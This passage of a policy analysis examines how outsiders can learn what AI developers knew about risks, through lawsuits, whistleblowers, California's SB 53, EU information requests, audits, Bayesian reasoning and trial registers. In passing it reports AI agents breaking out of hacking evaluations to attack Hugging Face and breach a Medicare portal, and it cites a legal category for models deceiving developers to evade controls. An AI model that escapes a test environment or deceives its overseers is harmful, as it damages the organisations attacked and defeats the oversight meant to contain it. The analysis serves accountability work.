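OpenAI argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behavior. The argument has some merit, since a developer cannot announce every odd thing an agent does, but it is a poor reason to refuse a direct question. US Representative Pat Ryan said he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. The date of the refusal matters because OpenAI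 also knew about the Medicare incident by August 12.

### Reasons for waiting

An ongoing investigation justifies some delay. OpenAI was searching billions of training and evaluation runs, and a hasty warning can make an agency's staff investigate a problem that does not exist. The company has since notified more than 100 organizations. But it only had to confirm one incident to warn Services Australia, and it could have said that the details might change.

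In September, OpenAI set itself a faster standard, saying it would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from August 12 would have ended on August 28, 13 days before the email to Services Australia. Applying the standard to an earlier case is slightly unfair, and the Medicare investigation may not have been minor, but the company evidently came to think this speed was practical. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had reported another breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. He credited new real-time monitoring, so the improvement may partly be in detection.

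Security is a good reason to tell the victim before the public, and to do so quickly. In the Medicare case, it was a good reason to keep the matter from the public until the portal went offline on September 15, but it does not justify the 29 days that passed before the agency knew.

The contractor defense applies to the incidents in Irregular's tests. Constantin argues that one faulty test environment is stronger evidence about how developers manage a supplier than about four separate models. That seems right about the cause, and it may explain why the developers learned of the problem so late. The date the company discovered it would show how much of the delay in detection was Irregular's fault.

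Once Irregular had told the developers, each company could decide whether and when to disclose. If all three heard in late July, Anthropic told the public within nine days and Meta within 15, while Google took at least 49. Some incidents may have required more checking than others, but Google said it had stayed silent because no announcement was necessary, not because it needed more time.

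## How internal evidence becomes public

Evidence of what a company knew usually comes out through a route the company did not choose, such as a lawsuit, an employee or a legal duty to report. Google confirmed the Gemini breaches only after a newspaper had reported them, and the path of OpenAI's Medicare notice became public because an Australian minister released government emails. Different routes expose different records, and few would reveal that a company never ran a study.

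### Court discovery and state subpoenas

Discovery in a lawsuit can uncover more of a company's internal evidence than any other channel. Plaintiffs can demand emails, drafts and test results, and can require employees and the company itself to answer questions under oath, in person or in writing. For example, they can ask a chatbot developer whether it ever measured the effects of long conversations on teenagers. If the company swears that it didn't, that is about the best evidence available that it left the risk unstudied, and a rejected budget request or a cancelled plan may show why.

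Internal company records will probably matter a great deal in lawsuits over AI. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that US courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable if the courts see the technology as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

The main weakness of discovery is that it comes late, because somebody must first be harmed and sue. State attorneys general can move earlier because consumer protection laws generally let them demand documents before they file a case. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that they wanted records on subjects including user retention, minors and sycophancy. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according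 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Investigators usually keep what they receive confidential until they sue, and even then they may black out parts of the complaint, as Kentucky did.

Much of what plaintiffs obtain also stays private. A company may withhold documents by claiming privilege, as the tobacco companies did, but it normally has to list them, and the dates and recipients on that list can be useful. A study that lawyers commissioned to prepare for a lawsuit is much harder to obtain than an ordinary test result.

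Companies hand over some documents in lawsuits under a protective order, which bars the plaintiff's lawyers from sharing them. The public has a qualified right to read the documents that lawyers file with the court, unless a judge seals them, but has no such right to documents that are never filed. If the case settles, the lawyers may have to return or destroy their copies. Minnesota's tobacco settlement was unusual in opening the companies' files to the public. When a case ends without publicity, the lack of published documents is weak evidence about what the company knew.

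Honest companies may be at a disadvantage in legal discovery. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that the AI companies that warn most candidly create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable, and they expect corporate lawyers to push for less candor. Their prediction fits what Meta's researchers said about the company's lawyers. A company can reply that its warnings show it took the danger seriously. A chief executive's speech about AI risk is also evidence only that the company knew of a general risk, not of a defect in a particular product.

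### Preserved and destroyed records

A US company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. On August 3, 2026, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material about the Hugging Face attack and the company's safety testing. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), made it hard for OpenAI to claim that it did not expect a lawsuit. The list covers how OpenAI discovered the attack, its internal reviews, its public statements, any complaints or recommendations about safeguards, and the staff who knew about these subjects. Those records would show who at OpenAI knew what when the company made its public statements.

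The letter was a request, but it warned that OpenAI could face court sanctions if it lost records and a lawsuit followed. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena for documents about the attack. Neither the letter nor the subpoena establishes that OpenAI broke the law, and the letter's account of the attack relies heavily on press reports.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, at least until it could show that it ran them safely. They had good reason, since one such test had led to the attack. But developers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so stopping them would leave part of that risk unstudied.

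What a court may infer from missing records depends on why they are missing. Under the federal rule for electronic records, a judge can order measures to repair the harm if a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and their loss hurts its opponent. A judge or jury may presume that the lost records were unfavorable to the company only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. In 2023, the judge in Epic Games' antitrust case against Google told jurors they could infer that deleted chat messages would have been unfavorable to Google. Google had argued that its efforts to keep messages were reasonable.

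This inference is a fairly crude substitute for the records. Jurors may conclude that a deleted file was bad for the company without knowing whether it held a test result or an embarrassing remark. The duty to preserve records applies only to those that exist, so a company that never studied a risk has to preserve only the complaints and warnings that should have prompted a study.

An EU product liability directive that takes effect in December 2026 and covers software will let European courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise, so an injured person could win without anyone learning what the company knew.

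### Employees who speak up

Lawyers have to describe the documents they want, which is difficult if they don't know a study exists, but an employee can tell them. Frances Haugen's documents, for example, included research that Facebook had left out of its letter to two senators. Employees can also describe research that managers stopped or never approved, which may not have produced a report.

Employees' accounts are less reliable about what a whole company did. Most Philip Morris employees had never heard of its Cologne laboratory, so one of them could have testified in good faith that the company did no research of the kind done there. Leaks are also selective. Employees' accounts are strongest when they name a document or meeting that others can check.

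Many employees stay quiet because they have signed confidentiality agreements, which forbid sharing company information, or non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticizing the company, even from public facts. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose vested equity, often a large part of their pay, unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement. Sam Altman apologized for the equity clause and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements.

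The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks the employees worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to tolerate public disclosure when other routes had failed.

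California adopted part of this in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), bars developers from punishing or contractually silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public.

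The protection also covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) reports that legislators removed contractors from the bill's coverage before it passed. A researcher who found that a chatbot made teenagers lonelier would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected legal violations.

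SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and to share those reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. This makes organizational silence less likely. It also creates a dated record of what leaders were told, though outsiders would still need legal discovery or a leak to see it.

In the EU, people who work with AI model providers can report suspected violations through a secure online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In 2027, Illinois will add protections similar to California's.

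### What California requires developers to report

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments under that framework, the results, and how much outsiders took part. They can include these summaries in a system card.

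The law doesn't prescribe any tests. It would expose a missing study only if the developer had promised one in its framework, because failing to follow the framework is a violation. A vague framework gives outsiders little to check.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits the law even more. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, certain autonomous crimes or a loss of control. The harms alleged in the chatbot suicide lawsuits fall outside this definition, so a developer could comply fully with the law without publishing anything about them.

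Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, so a 15-day limit would have expired by August 27, two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. But the breach probably did not qualify, because most categories of critical incident require injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California rather than to the agency whose portal was open.

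SB 53 comes closest to punishing downplaying in its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. That seems fair to a spokesperson who never saw a finding, and it means the state would need evidence of who knew what. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

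Some of the most useful information stays confidential. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Those summaries, the incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the public will get annual reports, but these will contain only anonymized totals, which cannot show what a particular company knew. Companies may also redact what they publish for reasons such as trade secrets and security. They must explain each redaction as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years, during which a plaintiff could ask for it.

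### The EU's power to demand answers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, and order corrections. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Refusing to answer a request can alone lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

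The Commission's AI Office used its power to request information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On November 6, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents their models had caused and which had happened in Europe.

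In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why the European Commission was questioning the two companies again. She said they had answered the first requests and reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, even when a regulator asks about every incident, a company can report only those it has noticed.

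These requests can reveal an unstudied risk, because the Commission can ask whether a provider did a particular kind of test. In the first round, the Commission asked how companies used outside experts and how they monitored models after release. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. This power is unusual among these channels because it can produce a missing study rather than only reveal that one is missing. But the evaluation, like any government test, would not show what the company already knew. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so the public may never see the full answers.

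The European Commission's authority over models still in testing is disputed. Some lawyers say the AI Act covers only models on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. A company could challenge that reading in court, and the ruling would determine whether the Act covers many of the incidents of 2026.

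### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois signed a similar law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that the law's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's and is much shorter than California's. Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. California legislators dropped a requirement from SB 53 that would have started audits in 2030.

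Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer cannot make the fee depend on the result, but it can require auditors to read documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

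An auditor could discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised, or that a public statement about catastrophic risk contradicts its files. Auditors have a legal right of access, so they could do more than METR could when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions. But the audit checks compliance with the law's duties, which use the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, and auditors need not ask whether the developer should have studied anything else.

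### Warnings to investors

Companies that sell shares to the US public must describe their main business risks in the "risk factors" section of their filings. This section is often franker than their marketing because investors can sue if it leaves out a serious risk. When a company first sells shares, investors generally don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of.

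That also makes the warnings hard to use as evidence. A statement that a product might harm users could be based on an internal study or on a lawyer's caution. Some companies even hide what they know by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle a federal regulator's charge that it had described misuse of user data as hypothetical when it knew a developer had already misused the data. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the charge.

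SpaceX, which owns the AI chatbot Grok, sold shares to the public in June 2026 and had to publish a prospectus. Lyn reports that OpenAI filed confidentially the same month, which lets regulators comment on a draft that outsiders cannot read. OpenAI must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. A prospectus shows what a company was willing to admit at the time, so readers can compare it with a system card or an advertisement from the same month. It would not normally reveal that a company had never run a particular study, because the rules require companies to disclose serious risks but not to research their products.

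### What each channel can answer

The table applies the five questions from the opening section to each channel.

| Channel | Did it have reason to suspect the risk? | Did it investigate? | What did it find? | Who knew? | What did it then say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and subpoenas | Yes, from complaints and emails | Yes, including sworn answers that no study exists | Yes, unless privileged or sealed | Yes, from recipients and testimony | Drafts can show who changed a statement |
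| Employees | Often | Only for work they knew about | Sometimes, but selectively | Partly | They can point out contradictions |
| California's reports | Catastrophic risks only | Only tests the developer says it did or promised | A summary by the developer | Rarely | The published report is itself a statement to check |
| EU requests | If the Commission asks | If the Commission asks | The Commission may learn, the public may not | If the Commission asks | The Commission can compare answers with public claims |
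| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Catastrophic risks only | Yes, for tests the developer promised | Partly, after redactions | Mostly who was responsible, not who read a result | Yes, on catastrophic risk |
| Securities filings | In general terms | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely, beyond the officers who signed | Yes, with a date |

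## Weighing the signs: unstudied risk or suppressed finding

None of these channels is likely to give outsiders a company's whole file. Outsiders usually have a few fragments, such as a leaked slide, a former employee's account and a press statement, and have to decide which explanation fits best.

### Signs an outsider can observe

| Sign | What it suggests | Innocent reading | What would help to settle it |
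|---|---|---|---|
| The company has no test, staff or data for the risk | Unstudied risk | The risk seemed remote, or outside researchers already covered it | Warnings the company had received by then |
| Lawyers or managers advise staff not to collect evidence | Deliberate avoidance | Privacy law limits what the company may record | Whether the advice also ruled out anonymous counts |
| Outsiders find the harm with simple tests | Unstudied risk | A recent update caused it, or the outsiders tried thousands of prompts and published the worst reply | How often the test succeeds, and on which version |
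| A study begins and then disappears | Suppressed finding | The method failed, or too few people took part | The date of the first objection to the method |
| A safeguard ships without explanation | Suppressed finding | The company was being cautious, copied a competitor or feared helping attackers | Test results from before the safeguard |
| Wording becomes milder between drafts | Downplaying, or a suppressed finding if a result disappears | An editor corrected an exaggeration | The data behind the original wording |
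| Someone who knew of the evidence denies that it exists | Suppressed finding | The briefing was vague, or the question was narrower than it sounded | The briefing and the exact question |

A missing test is weak evidence on its own, because no company can study everything. It matters more when outsiders have found the harm easily, as a police officer and university researchers did with General Motors' ignition switch. A company that seems to have missed a danger this easy to find probably wasn't looking for it, but it could also have found the danger and kept quiet. Easy discovery therefore mainly rules out the excuse that nobody could have known.

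GM's stronger switch of 2006 is an example of an unexplained safeguard. Manufacturers often improve parts without having found a danger, but GM also kept the old part number, which is harder to explain innocently.

Outsiders often cannot see the problem that an AI model's safeguards were meant to fix. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed companies' safety reports and found that they rarely included tests from both before and after the developer added safeguards. A good score with safeguards in place could mean that the safeguards solved a serious problem or that there was never much of a problem.

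Milder wording is sometimes more accurate. It would have been for Meta's slide about "one in three teen girls", which overstated the survey's result.

### How much a sign should change the odds

The value of a sign depends on how often it would appear if the innocent reading were true. A *likelihood* is the probability of seeing the sign if a particular explanation is correct. The *likelihood ratio* compares two explanations by dividing one likelihood by the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for using it:

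posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose studies disappear at 60% of companies that suppress findings and at 30% of companies that do not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who put the odds of suppression at one to four before learning that studies had disappeared (the prior odds) should raise them to one to two afterward (the posterior odds).

The same method works with three explanations. In an example with made-up numbers, an outsider starts with a 50% probability that a company never studied a risk, 30% that organizational silence explains what happened, and 20% that the company suppressed a finding.

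A dated internal result showing harm then comes to light. This would be very unlikely if the company had never studied the risk (0.02), but still possible, because the date could be wrong or the document could concern another product. It would be much more likely under organizational silence (0.5) and slightly more likely still under suppression (0.6), because employees who see managers bury a result have an extra reason to leak it.

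Next, an executive who had been briefed on the result says publicly that no such evidence exists. The probability of this would be 0.5 under suppression, 0.05 under organizational silence, where the briefing might have mentioned the result only in passing, and 0.05 if the company had never studied the risk.

After each event, the outsider multiplies each probability by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the three add up to 100%.

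| Step | Unstudied risk | Organizational silence | Suppressed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Likelihood of the internal result | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Product (total 0.28) | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Probability after the result | 4% | 54% | 43% |
| Likelihood of the denial | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Probability after the denial | 1% | 11% | 88% |

Rounding makes one row add up to 101%.

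The internal result nearly rules out an unstudied risk but barely separates organizational silence from suppression, because the likelihood ratio between them is only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The ratio for the denial is 10, but that depends on the executive having been briefed. An executive who had never heard of the result might deny it just as readily under either explanation, so an outsider would learn almost nothing from the denial.

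The 0.02 is the chance of seeing such a document if the company had never studied the risk. Reading it as a 2% chance that the company never studied the risk is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. That second probability also depends on the outsider's starting estimates. If the outsider had started at 95% for an unstudied risk, 3% for organizational silence and 2% for suppression, the same document would have left a 41% chance that the company never studied it.

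### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can look up the right starting probabilities for a case like this. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) describes several reasonable options. A researcher can give every explanation the same starting probability, try several sets of starting probabilities, or report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting probabilities. The next table shows how the probability of suppression changes with the starting probability.

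| Starting probabilities (unstudied, silence, suppressed) | Suppressed, after the result | Suppressed, after the denial |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 43% | 88% |
| One third each | 54% | 92% |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 25% | 77% |

People who start with very different views still disagree after learning of the internal result, but after the company's denial, they all consider suppression the most likely explanation.

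The list of explanations can matter more than the starting probabilities. Fairfield and Charman recommend listing every serious explanation at the start, and starting again if a new one turns up. The example leaves out the possibility that the company withheld a study because it was inconclusive, which is roughly Meta's account of Project Mercury. If this explanation starts at 10%, the other three are reduced in proportion. Under it, the internal result has a probability of 0.5 and the denial 0.3, since an executive might sincerely think that a bad study is not evidence. The final probability of suppression then falls from 88% to 71%, and most of the difference goes to the new explanation.

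Fairfield and Charman warn that putting numbers on this sort of evidence is partly arbitrary. They think the method is more useful for finding exactly where people disagree. Two readers of the Project Mercury filings may be equally suspicious of Meta but disagree about how often a company would stop an experiment halfway for purely scientific reasons. They could investigate that, for instance, by looking at other studies Meta stopped.

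### Evidence that is not independent

The calculation goes wrong if the outsider counts the same information twice. Suppose a spokesperson repeats the executive's denial the next day from the same prepared statement. Multiplying by the denial's likelihoods again would raise the probability of suppression from 88% to 99%, although nobody has learned anything new. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, explain that each probability must take into account the evidence already presented. Once the company has prepared its statement, a spokesperson will probably repeat it whichever explanation is true, so the likelihood ratio for the repetition is close to 1.

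Prosecutors in a 1964 robbery case in Los Angeles treated related signs as if they were independent. They asked a mathematician to multiply the probabilities of six features of the couple witnesses had described, including a man with a beard (1 in 10) and a man with a mustache (1 in 4). He arrived at 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because men with beards often have mustaches too. The individual probabilities also had no reliable source.

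Reports about companies overlap in much the same way. Three newspapers may describe one leaked memo, and a lawsuit may then quote the newspapers. For example, the letter that attorneys general sent to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack adds little to the press reports it relied on. Two employees' accounts of the same meeting are more useful if the employees did not discuss them beforehand.

### Leaks that show only the worst documents

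Because leaks are selective, each leaked document is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a harmless product goes through 40 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarming result is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

An employee searching for an alarming result would therefore probably find one even if the product were harmless. If the product were harmful, the employee would almost certainly find one, so the likelihood ratio between a harmful and a harmless product is only about 1.15. An alarming result would be much stronger evidence of harm if the outsider had picked one of the 40 tests at random. If a harmful product failed each test 80% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time, the ratio would be 0.80/0.05, or 16.

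Leaks can also distort the picture of who knew. A leaker who suspects a cover-up will choose the emails that went to senior executives, and may never have seen the later study that explained the result away. Companies select too, by publishing their favorable results, so weighing the leaked documents against the published ones doesn't necessarily give the right answer.

Outsiders can ask how many tests the company ran, who chose the documents, and whether anyone repeated the alarming test. But the company may be the only one that knows the answers, unless someone kept a list of its studies from the start.

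### Detecting missing studies from a complete register

US drug regulation provides such a list. A drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug. It must say beforehand exactly how it will collect and analyze the data, and later submit the raw data and the results obtained with those methods. The agency's statisticians then check the results. The FDA's files therefore include trials that went badly.

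In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these files to find out what was missing from medical journals. They identified 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for an article about each one. When they found none, they wrote to the manufacturer.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the result as positive instead | No article found |
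|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have thought 48 of the trials, or 94%, had succeeded. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials successful, or 51%. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Every drug still did better than a placebo when the researchers combined its trials, so the articles exaggerated a real benefit.

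The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgment are the clearest evidence of downplaying. In each of these trials, the company's planned main result was not statistically significant. Nine articles left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a better one. Comparing an article with the registered plan shows these changes because the company could not rewrite the plan.

The 23 missing articles are harder to explain because Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit them or journals had turned them down. They also left out articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished even though those articles had reported them. The editor of the journal that published the study said the journal had made a conscious effort since 2002 to print more negative results, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical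 Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. Some drug companies replied that they put results on their websites, Medical News Today reported.

The study also measured whether the drugs worked, not whether they were dangerous, so a missing trial may have shown only that a drug did no better than a placebo.

Without the FDA's list, researchers might not have noticed the gap. A common check for missing trials is a funnel plot, which shows each trial's result against its precision. If small trials with poor results are missing, the plot usually looks lopsided. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* applied this check to the published trials from the same dataset and found no visible asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs, possibly because the missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median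 of 146 patients compared with 153.

Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of older negative trials by the same study's count. Stricter registration and reporting rules may explain the change, but the newer trials were also about three times as large. Five of the eight negative trials without an accurate article were unpublished trials of one drug, vilazodone, so an improved average can hide a product with a poor record.

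A complete register is less useful if the public cannot read all of it. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that the FDA, when asked for its files on six antidepressants, released them without the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had shown no significant benefit. Data for four of these trials were on a manufacturer's website.

### A register for AI evaluations

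AI developers have no comparable register. Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval* that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little information about whether the company ran other tests that it didn't report. They propose that evaluators write down their goals and methods before testing a model, then document any changes to the plan.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled public records on 635 AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. None of the records linked to a plan registered in advance, but this may only be because the paper's sources do not collect such links. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so an outsider could seldom compare a developer's score with an independent one. Independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for most others, but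 this is not evidence about the private tests developers run before release.

To repeat the antidepressant comparison for AI, outsiders would need a register with:

- an entry made before each test, giving the model version, the risk, the method and the score that would cause concern;
- every test that begins, including those the developer abandons;
- results and raw data held by a body the developer does not control;
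- public access to enough of each entry to match it with a system card.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes similar rules for auditing AI agents that do research. Each audit is registered before it runs, and every audit that starts counts, even if nobody completes it. Counting unfinished audits prevents a developer from stopping one that is going badly and retrying until the score improves.

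The hardest problem is making the register complete. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but AI developers generally need no such approval to release a model. A developer could run tests informally first and register only those it expected to pass. An auditor could check for this by comparing the register with the developer's computing logs.

Developers also test many versions of a model during training, and registering every quick check would make the important results hard to find. The rule could apply only to named risks and to models that a company releases or uses for its own work. For a dangerous capability such as hacking, it might be enough to publish an entry without details and send the full result to a regulator.

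A complete register would help distinguish an unstudied risk from a suppressed finding. A risk with no entry would not have been formally tested. An entry with no published result would show that the company had started a test and owed an explanation. The register would not show who decided against publication, so the company's emails would still matter. The rule might also discourage some tests unless the law required developers to run them. Polinsky and Shavell found this problem with compulsory disclosure.

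### Applying the signs to OpenAI

The signs can help readers judge whether OpenAI had counted distressed ChatGPT users and kept the result private before it published its first estimates in October 2025.

| Sign | Public record before the October 2025 estimates |
|---|---|
| No test, staff or data | Partly present: OpenAI had the conversations and staff studying emotional reliance, but reportedly no search for signs of distress in March 2025 |
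| Advice not to collect evidence | None known |
| Outsiders find the harm easily | Partly present: users sent OpenAI's leaders worrying emails, though these were complaints and not tests |
| A study that disappears | None known, and OpenAI published its study of emotional use |
| An unexplained safeguard | None known, and OpenAI announced that it would send some distressed users to a more careful model |
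| Milder wording between drafts | No drafts are public |
| A denial by someone who knew | None known |

The public record contains no such advice, drafts or denials, but this is only slightly reassuring because most such evidence would be in files that outsiders have not seen. The two partial signs both point toward an unstudied risk. But the Raine family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's system had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm by April 2025. If the system scored other users' messages too, someone could have added up the flags for a rough count. That would make the failure to count harder to excuse, but it is not evidence that anyone added them up.

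The record therefore supports the conclusion that OpenAI had reason to suspect the problem by March 2025 and, as far as outsiders know, did not measure how common it was until after GPT-5 came out that August. It does not support the claim that the company suppressed an earlier estimate or avoided making one for fear of the answer.

An internal email from early 2025 that reported such an estimate to the executives who approved OpenAI's public safety statements would change that conclusion.
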